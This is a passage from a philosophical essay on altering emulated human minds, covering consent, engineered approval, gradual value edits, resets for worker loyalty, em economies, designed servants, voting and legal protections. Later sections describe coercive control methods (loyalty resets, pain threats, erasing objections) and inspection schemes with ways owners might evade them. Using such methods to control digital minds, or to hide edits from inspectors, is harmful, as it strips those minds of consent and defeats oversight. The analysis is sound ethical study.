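The engineers usually don't need to decide between these arguments, because they can run the emulation unaltered and ask whether it consents to the change. Prior consent is needed only if the unaltered emulation couldn't answer, for example because a fault would make it wake in agony. Repairing the fault would then be acceptable whether or not the emulation is Dave. If it is Dave, he has already consented, and if it is somebody new, the repair is for that person's benefit, as when parents agree to an operation for a baby.

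Dave might also ask the engineers to make sure his emulation doesn't mind being an emulation. This request is much harder to defend, because nobody would ever learn whether the emulation would have minded without the change.

### When one copy consents for another

If two copies have identical states, one copy's answer is excellent evidence of what the other would say. Supporters of consent by proxy can argue that asking both is a formality, like asking one person the same question twice.

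Identical copies of a person stop being identical once an engineer tells them which one will be altered. The copy in Iceland might agree that the copy in Singapore should lose ten years of memories to save storage, since he gives up nothing himself, but the copy in Singapore has good reason to object. Evidence that someone would agree is also not the same as their agreement. A husband may know exactly what his wife would say about an operation, but if she is awake, surgeons still have to ask her.

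Before he is copied, Dave could agree to let a coin toss decide which copy gets the edit. This is fairer because he expects to continue as both copies. Each copy should still be free to change his mind, as volunteers in medical research are.

In the fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, set in 2040, one agreement binds a whole family of copies. LoadBear is an emulated man whose running copies have agreed that anyone may download his first saved state and put him to work on certain terms. Each new copy wakes with memories that end at his death and learns that the agreement already applies to him, though he has never accepted it himself. The rules for editing a copy are stricter than those for waking one. Anyone who wants to edit a running LoadBear must get his own permission, or have a recognized third party confirm that editing him without it is the least bad option.

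Copying also lets an engineer search for a wording that gets consent. Suppose each wording of a request has a 2 percent chance of persuading Dave, and the engineer tries 100 wordings, each on a separate copy. The chance that at least one copy agrees is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. The engineer could then delete the copies, restore Dave to the state they started from, and use the wording that worked. Dave would seem to have been asked once and to have agreed freely. Consent obtained this way should not count, so someone independent would need a log of every copy that refused.

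### Approval after the change

Suppose an engineer makes Dave value loyalty above honesty without asking him, and the altered Dave is glad of the change. People often approve of changes they never agreed to. Children don't consent to learning fairness, and an addict may later thank the relatives who forced him into treatment. The altered Dave is also the one who has to live with his values, so changing them back against his will would repeat the original wrong.

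An edit that changes a person's values can also make them approve of the change, so their approval is evidence that the edit was good only to the extent that it left them able to object. Suppose an edit has an even chance of being good for Dave. If he would approve 99 percent of the time after a good edit and 98 percent after a bad one, his approval raises the probability that the edit was good from 50 percent to only 50.3 percent. If a bad edit would leave him critical enough to approve only 30 percent of the time, his approval raises that probability to 77 percent.

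Bostrom and Shulman call the problem engineered consent. They think nobody should create a mind that will probably suffer, even one that would be glad to exist. By the same reasoning, an engineer couldn't excuse putting Dave in constant pain by also making him grateful for it.

Later approval may therefore be a good reason to leave an edit in place, but it doesn't excuse the engineer for making it.

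### Altering a copy as a trial

Before an important edit, Dave could have engineers alter a copy of him, watch the copy for a week and then have it deleted. This would give him better information about the edit than any patient has ever had about a treatment. Dave would agree to the trial before being copied, so the copy would remember agreeing. When the copy was deleted, Dave would lose only a week of memories he would not otherwise have had.

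The altered copy may object to being deleted. If the edit has made him enjoy life more, he will probably want to keep living, so the better the trial goes, the stronger his objection is likely to be. If the edit has instead removed his fear of death, he may accept deletion calmly, but the edit will have produced that acceptance. Earlier consent doesn't override his objection, because volunteers in medical trials can withdraw even if they promised not to.

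Engineers could avoid most of the problem by pausing the copy and storing it. In the fictional FAQ, owners should do the same with a LoadBear they no longer want. Storing one trial copy would be expensive but not absurd at the 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes estimated earlier for a human brain. Storage would still leave somebody paused indefinitely, so Dave should agree in advance on when the copy will run again and who will pay for it. If he won't accept those terms, he should not start the trial.

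### A hundred small edits

A series of edits can add up to a change that someone would never have agreed to. Suppose Dave has one edit a day for 100 days. Each edit replaces a different 1 percent of his original memories with invented ones and makes honesty matter slightly less to him. Every day he approves the next edit. By the end, he remembers nothing of his life before the edits, and he lies whenever it is useful.

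Suppose the weight Dave gives to honesty starts at 100 and falls by one point a day, and at every stage he will accept any value within 10 points of his current one. He would accept each edit, including the one from 1 to 0. But the Dave of the first day would accept nothing below 90. If engineers had saved a copy of him and asked it to approve each edit, it would have stopped the series after the tenth. So Dave's consent to each edit doesn't mean that the original Dave would have consented to the final result.

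Whether the last person is still Dave depends on the theory of identity:

| Account | After 100 daily edits |
|---|---|
| Biological | He isn't Dave, who died with his brain, so the edits can't have killed Dave |
| Psychological, if a chain of day-to-day links is enough | He is Dave |
| Psychological, if he needs direct links to the start | He isn't Dave, though perhaps no single edit ended Dave's life |
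| Closest continuer | He is Dave, if each step is small enough and no closer copy exists |
| Parfit | Little of what matters has survived, whatever we call him |
| Branching | The same as the psychological account it is combined with |

The best argument for chains is that ordinary people rely on them. An old woman may remember nothing of being three, but she remembers being 30, and at 30 she remembered being ten. Few people think the three-year-old has died.

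But on this account, whether Dave survives can depend on the timing of the edits. If engineers paused him and made all 100 edits to the file before restarting him, no intermediate Dave would wake, and the chain would break in one step. The resulting brain would differ from the one in the gradual series mainly in lacking memories of those 100 days. It seems odd that one of these people should be Dave and the other someone else. Parfit's view avoids this problem because it implies that Dave loses nearly everything that matters in both cases.

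Slow change in ordinary life also has different causes from the edits. A man who becomes less honest over 30 years has usually responded to things that happened to him, and could have responded differently. The edited Dave changed because an engineer altered numbers. If psychological survival requires the right kind of cause, the invented memories don't count as a continuation of Dave's mind, though the memories that remain at each stage still do.

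The question of consent may not depend on which theory is right. If Dave ceases to exist somewhere in the series, he has agreed to something like his own death without being told, and if he survives, he has become someone he would have despised. Either way, the engineers should have described the hundredth edit to him before making the first.

### Safeguards

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of an emulation could observe the effects of an alteration and then approve or veto it. This deals with engineered approval, because the alteration hasn't changed the saved state that judges it. It would also have stopped Dave's series of edits at the tenth.

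The judge is also a person, and somebody has to decide what happens to him afterwards. Waking him may affect whether the altered man is Dave. On a psychological theory with a non-branching clause, waking him would create a second continuation, and neither one would be Dave. On a closest-continuer theory, the saved state would probably be Dave, and the altered man would not. Anyone who holds one of these theories has a reason not to run the saved state and to rely on a different safeguard.

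A veto could also give an old saved state too much power. Many people at 50 have values that would have dismayed them at 15, and few would let their teenage selves undo those changes. Carrying out the veto would also end the altered person's stream of experience, because it restores the old state. For this reason, a rollback in the LoadBear story requires Dave's prior consent. But if the altered Dave must agree to each reversal at the time, an edit that makes him refuse can never be reversed.

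A time limit would reduce both problems. Dave could agree before the edit that for one week a copy run from his saved state may reverse it, whatever the altered Dave wants. If the edit were reversed, he would lose at most a week, and once the week had passed, his new values would be his own.

A waiting period before the edit is simpler. It protects against passing moods and pressure from friends, but the rules would have to specify whether to count simulated or outside time. If the wait were 30 days of simulated time, an emulation running 120 times faster than biological people could complete it in six hours, which leaves little time for advice from outside. One running at 1/120 of normal speed would have to wait almost ten years. The rules could require a minimum of both simulated and outside time, with exceptions for slow emulations. Nobody should have to wait 30 days for relief from pain,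 particularly when an engineer can easily undo the edit.

An independent advocate could notice changes that Dave can't. The disagreements between patients with stimulators and their relatives are a good reason to have one, though in those studies nobody knows which side was right. An advocate who disliked Dave's new opinions might describe them as damage. The advocate should therefore check facts, such as whether Dave understood the edit and how many copies refused it, and not decide which values he ought to have.

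Finally, Dave could write an advance directive. In psychiatry, patients who sign a Ulysses contract agree in advance to treatment or detention, even if they resist when the time comes. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, ethicists have proposed such contracts mainly for bipolar disorder and addiction. They are controversial because the patient is probably still legally competent when doctors enforce them. Emulation adds a further problem, because after enough alteration the directive may bind a different person.

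A directive that forbids edits is safer than one that permits them. If Dave forbids changes to his values and later regrets it, he is still there to cancel the directive, but after a bad change that he permitted, he may no longer want to correct it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly think that society should avoid early permanent choices that could remove its will to reverse them.

Dave can't enforce any of this from inside the computer. Whoever controls the machine can edit him while he is paused, and can delete his memory of having refused. He would need somebody outside who holds a copy of the directive and has the right to inspect the files.

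## Altering emulated people for work or obedience

Whoever controls the computer running an emulated person may profit from changing that person. An employer could train one emulated accountant and then run as many copies as there were computers for, whereas a living accountant is a single worker who tires, sleeps and may leave for a better job. If the emulated accountant worked best on Tuesday morning, the employer could save that state and restore it whenever the accountant became tired, bored or rebellious.

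A reset would take far less time than a night's sleep. If Dave's emulation fills 1.3 petabytes spread over 4,500 GPUs, each GPU has to reload about 290 gigabytes. At 5 gigabytes a second, that takes about a minute.

### An economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, gives the most detailed picture of what employers would do with this power. He assumes that emulations, or "ems", are cheap to make and run, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs to rent, making another copy is profitable, so wages keep falling. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of hardware costs by the time engineers have scanned about 1,000 people.

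Ems would do most of their work through "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire at its end. Many would exist for about an hour to do a single task. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. For example, an em who works 12 hours a day needs a computer for all 24, so a series of fresh copies would do twice as much work on the same machine. The employer loses whatever each spur learned. Hanson thinks ems would see a spur's end as something they chose not to remember, not as a death.

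Hanson doubts that engineers could redesign emulated minds, because brains are too complex for more than small adjustments, such as weakening an interest in art, sex or parenting. In his scenario, employers get willing workers mainly by choosing whom to copy. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he predicted that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay the loans for their hardware. He also raised the possibility that someone could drug or torture a copy, see how its values changed, and try again from the same saved state. Hanson did not advocate such experiments, and he suspected that human values were already varied and flexible enough to make them unnecessary. But he thought somebody would probably do them if they worked.

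He does approve of the em world as a whole, largely because it would contain a huge number of people who found their lives worth living. But the market would have selected these people partly for being content with hard lives, and how much such contentment should count is disputed.

The forecast also depends on emulations arriving while other AI is still less than halfway to human abilities. AI has advanced much faster since 2016 than this assumes. If ordinary software can do an accountant's work, few employers will pay for an emulated accountant. The main remaining reason to alter emulated people would then be to control particular individuals, such as dissidents.

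### Resetting for loyalty

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how resetting could keep workers loyal as well as fresh. By a "superorganism" he means a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Its members might work as follows:

1. They save an emulation's state regularly and identify the one in which it works best.
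2. For each short task, they start a copy from that state and delete it when the task is done.
3. For a longer job, one copy learns what the job requires, and they save its state again and use that for the short tasks.

Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks of less than an hour. Because copies start with the same motives, the group can also learn about all of them by examining a few through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. New experiences might later change a copy's values, so members agree to be deleted before that can happen. In an army run this way, every soldier would have just passed a loyalty test.

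The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best ones and delete the others. It could alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs or brain surgery, though Shulman expects most of those copies to end up impaired or mentally ill.

Even a selfish person might have a reason to alter their copies. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will usually do best if B and C also care equally about each other. A therefore has a motive to make them less selfish than A is.

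Shulman predicts that superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated market, but he doesn't recommend this. He warns that identical officials, constantly replaced with copies from one saved state, could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. He proposes using some of the same methods to give early emulations benevolent values, through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

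Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also considers changing emulations' motives for safety, for instance with the digital equivalent of drugs. Bostrom leaves open whether this would be precise enough to make a much more intelligent emulation safe, and notes that ethics might limit experiments with such changes.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, extends the idea to whole societies. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he argues that copying people could make the economy double every year or even every month. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), he suggests that a society of digital people might stay the same for billions of years, because ageing, death, population change and natural disasters would no longer disrupt it. He presents this as a possibility, not a goal, and thinks competition between societies might prevent it. Resets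 would make such stability easier to achieve, because officials who returned to the same state every morning would not grow disillusioned with their ruler over time.

### Whether the workers would be slaves

Hanson thinks slavery would be possible but rarely worthwhile. He told Gizmodo that it offers little profit when free workers earn close to subsistence wages.

This argument works only near the bottom of Hanson's range of wages. An owner who pays only for an em's hardware saves 9 percent of the wage if a free em earns 1.1 times the hardware's cost, but 75 percent if a free em earns four times the cost. The argument also assumes that free workers and slaves would produce the same amount. If free workers refused to be deleted every hour and slaves couldn't refuse, owners would also get Shulman's severalfold increase. Hanson can reply that free ems would accept working as spurs, but that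 reply depends heavily on his prediction about how they would feel about ending.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) predicts that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. He argues that most people would not regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human. Humans would decide whose brains to copy and would choose docile people. Owners could give a few dozen copies of a worker life-or-death incentives to find out exactly what the worker could do, then threaten the other copies with terrible pain if they did worse. In a review for Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why owners wouldn't just copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint.

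Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that they do not motivate today's most productive people. Caplan answered, also on Econlib, that this evidence comes from workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. This is only one example, and the scientists may also have worked hard because they feared an American attack.

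Caplan's point about information is stronger. An owner who threatened to kill every ordinary slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 percent of them, whereas an owner of copies could set each one a target it could certainly meet. Somebody would still have to check the work, however. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checked once a day would leave fast ems unsupervised for years of their own time. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience almost three years between checks. The owner would need emulated overseers and would have to keep them loyal too.

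Caplan calls his scenario a great outcome for humans, but only because he thinks ems would not be conscious. If they were conscious and treated as he predicts, it would be an atrocity.

### People designed to serve

Owners would not need to threaten workers who wanted to serve. In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen defends making such beings. According to a discussion published by IEET, he thinks that an artificial intelligence could be a person in the full moral sense, and that designing one to be a dedicated servant is possible and need not be wrong. He agrees that enslaving any person is wrong, whatever they are made of, but he distinguishes a designed servant from a slave because the servant would be pursuing its own ends rather than being made to serve someone else's.

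Suppose engineers build Ada from scratch to love sorting other people's post. She enjoys her days and is glad to exist. If her makers had given her different desires, they would arguably have made somebody else, so Ada can't complain that she missed a better life.

One objection is that this would also justify genetically engineering humans to be eager servants. Petersen replies that few ethical theories can explain why even that would be wrong, and that the explanations they do offer don't apply to robots.

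Other philosophers locate the wrong in what the makers do, even if Ada is no worse off:

- *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, argues that people would probably owe more to beings they created than to human strangers, much as parents owe more to their children. A good parent wants more for a child than a life barely worth living.
- In a later paper, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that a designed person should appreciate their own worth and be free to explore other values. If Ada would happily die to save a parcel, she values herself too little, even if she never suffers.
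- *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), by Bartek Chomanski, concedes that making such servants could sometimes be beneficial, but argues that their makers would be manipulative.
- Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing a being with moral status to be a willing servant would violate its autonomy.

Petersen can answer that nobody chooses their first desires, and that parents shape their children too. This answer is convincing only if Ada can reconsider. If she could leave, and some servants like her did leave, her staying would be good evidence that the life suits her. If her makers removed her ability to want anything else, her contentment is evidence only that they succeeded in designing her to be content.

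Bostrom and Shulman take a middle position. They hold that giving an AI specific motives is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. They also hold that an AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it.

### Editing someone or creating someone new

Petersen's defence applies best to a being with no earlier wishes. An emulated person always has earlier wishes, because the emulation starts as a copy of somebody. If an engineer edits Dave to love filing, Dave loses plans he already had, which gives him a complaint that Ada lacks even if the two end up with exactly the same values.

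An engineer might try to avoid this by copying Dave's file, editing the copy before it runs, and starting it under the name Ned. It is unclear whether this alters Dave or creates somebody new. On the branching view, Ned may be one of Dave's continuations, in which case the engineer has altered Dave without his consent. On a psychological theory with a non-branching clause, Ned is somebody new as long as the original Dave is also running. The engineer could then avoid wronging Dave just by keeping the original running, which is hard to believe.

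It seems better to ask how much of Dave is left in Ned. If Ned remembers Dave's daughter but no longer wants to see her, he has lost something that Dave cared about. If the engineer deletes nearly everything except Dave's skills, Ned is more like Ada. But Dave himself still has a complaint if he never agreed to this use of his scan.

Employers could also avoid editing by selecting the right person. Suppose Sam sincerely enjoys serving others, understands what copying involves, and agrees to a million copies. Nobody has changed his values, but Bostrom and Shulman warn about this case, in which the copies of one unusually compliant person become "an enormous exploited underclass". Even if no copy objects, other workers lose their jobs or have to accept the same terms.

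Some copies of Sam will probably change their minds. If a copy has doubts after a month and the owner restores its state from the first day, the owner has deleted those doubts and gone from selecting workers to altering them. A reset can also be harmless, as when Sam asks for one after a bad night. One way to distinguish the two cases would be to allow resets only on a schedule the worker had agreed to, and never in response to an objection.

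### Rules on work, copying and votes

Bostrom and Shulman propose that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if the AI can give it. For an emulated person, this rule would forbid Caplan's threats, but it wouldn't protect Sam's copies, who all agree, or Ned, whose agreement the engineer produced. Bostrom and Shulman therefore also want limits on copying, so that companies can't create minds whose lives would not be good enough. They point out that a company has no parental instincts to restrain it.

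A minimum wage would make copies more expensive and so reduce their number. Hanson told Gizmodo that a higher minimum wage would make businesspeople more eager to evade it with hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement.

Copying also threatens elections. Suppose 50 million voters are evenly split and one party starts a million copies of a loyal member. It wins by 26 million to 25 million. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society must either regulate the creation of such voters or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Each of the possible rules has a cost:

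| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each emulated person | Emulated people having no say | Parties can win by making copies |
| One vote shared by all copies of a person | Winning by making copies | Copies who have lived apart for decades must share a vote |
| Votes in proportion to running speed, which Hanson thinks feasible | Large numbers of very slow copies outvoting everyone | People who can pay for speed get more votes, and officials must monitor how fast everyone runs |
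| Less political power for illegally made copies, which Bostrom and Shulman suggest | Profiting from secret mass copying | Copies lose power because of what their makers did |

None of these rules stops an owner from editing emulated people who can already vote. A company with a million emulated employees could change the result of an election this way without making any new copies.

Copying could similarly dilute welfare payments. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses how to share resources with minds that people can mass-produce. If a fixed fund pays 8 billion people $10,000 a year each and 800 billion copies then qualify for equal shares, everyone's payment falls to $99 a year. That might cover the electricity for a very cheap emulation, but it wouldn't feed a human.

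The LessWrong post *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too closely modelled on human rights declarations. The problem with votes supports this complaint, because such declarations depend on the idea of "one person", which copying undermines. A reply, apparently from Bostrom or Shulman, describes the list as the working outline of an abandoned book.

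### Rights to mental integrity

Some laws already protect the human mind from interference. Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". Editing Dave against his will looks like a clear violation if "everyone" includes emulations, which a court would have to decide first. The same article requires consent in medicine and prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. Its drafters had biological cloning in mind, so the prohibition probably wouldn't cover copying an emulation's file.

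Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. An emulated person has no brain activity in the literal sense, so this protection might instead belong to the person who was scanned, since the scan is certainly information from a brain. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. Deletion is a sensible remedy for a recording, but deleting a running emulation could kill the person the law was meant to protect.

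The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed further rights in 2017, including a right to psychological continuity, which would protect people's identity from changes they had not agreed to. This right fits Dave's case well, but it would not help Ada, who has no earlier self to protect. It would help Ned only if the law treated him as a continuation of Dave.

To cover emulated people properly, a law would have to mention them explicitly and treat a reset as an alteration. It would also need a remedy other than deletion, such as moving the person to a computer that the offender doesn't control.

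### Inspecting a computer that someone else owns

Even a well-written law may be impossible to enforce if nobody can see the offence. Hanson noted in 1994 that torturing an emulated mind would leave no direct physical evidence. Resetting the mind would also erase the victim's memory of it.

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers, and compare this to protecting children from abuse at home. They suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to the machine, report whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memories so legitimate secrets stay private. Its source code could be public. In an earlier paper, Shulman proposes monitoring teams for countries that don't trust each other. Each team would include copies from both sides, any member could raise the alarm, and all messages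 would be short and public.

If the inspector is itself a person, using one creates another worker who is tested for loyalty and regularly reset. Using ordinary software as the inspector would avoid this problem, if the software could recognize abuse. The inspector also can't safely run on the owner's hardware, because the owner could edit it or feed it false data. It would need its own computer and physical access to the owner's.

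Exact reruns could reveal secret edits without relying on anybody's memory. Every hour, the owner's computer would calculate a short code from Dave's complete state and send it to an outside registry, along with codes for his inputs and random numbers. Changing even one bit of his state would change the code. The registry would then decide at random whether to check that hour. If it did, inspectors would rerun the hour from the saved starting state under the permitted rules. If Dave had been secretly edited during that hour, the final code from the rerun would differ from the one the owner's computer had sent.

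If the registry checked 1 percent of hours, it would have a 1 percent chance of catching an owner who made one secret edit, but about a 97 percent chance of catching one who made an edit every day for a year. Rerunning an hour might make Dave feel again whatever he felt the first time, so inspectors should read the log of his inputs first and not rerun an hour if the log already shows abuse.

This check would find edits to declared emulations, but it couldn't find a copy on a secret computer. An emulation that needs 4,500 GPUs, each drawing about a kilowatt, would use as much electricity as a few thousand homes, so it would be hard to hide. But Hanson's economy assumes much cheaper emulations. By the time employers could afford a million copies of Dave, one more might use too little electricity to be noticed.
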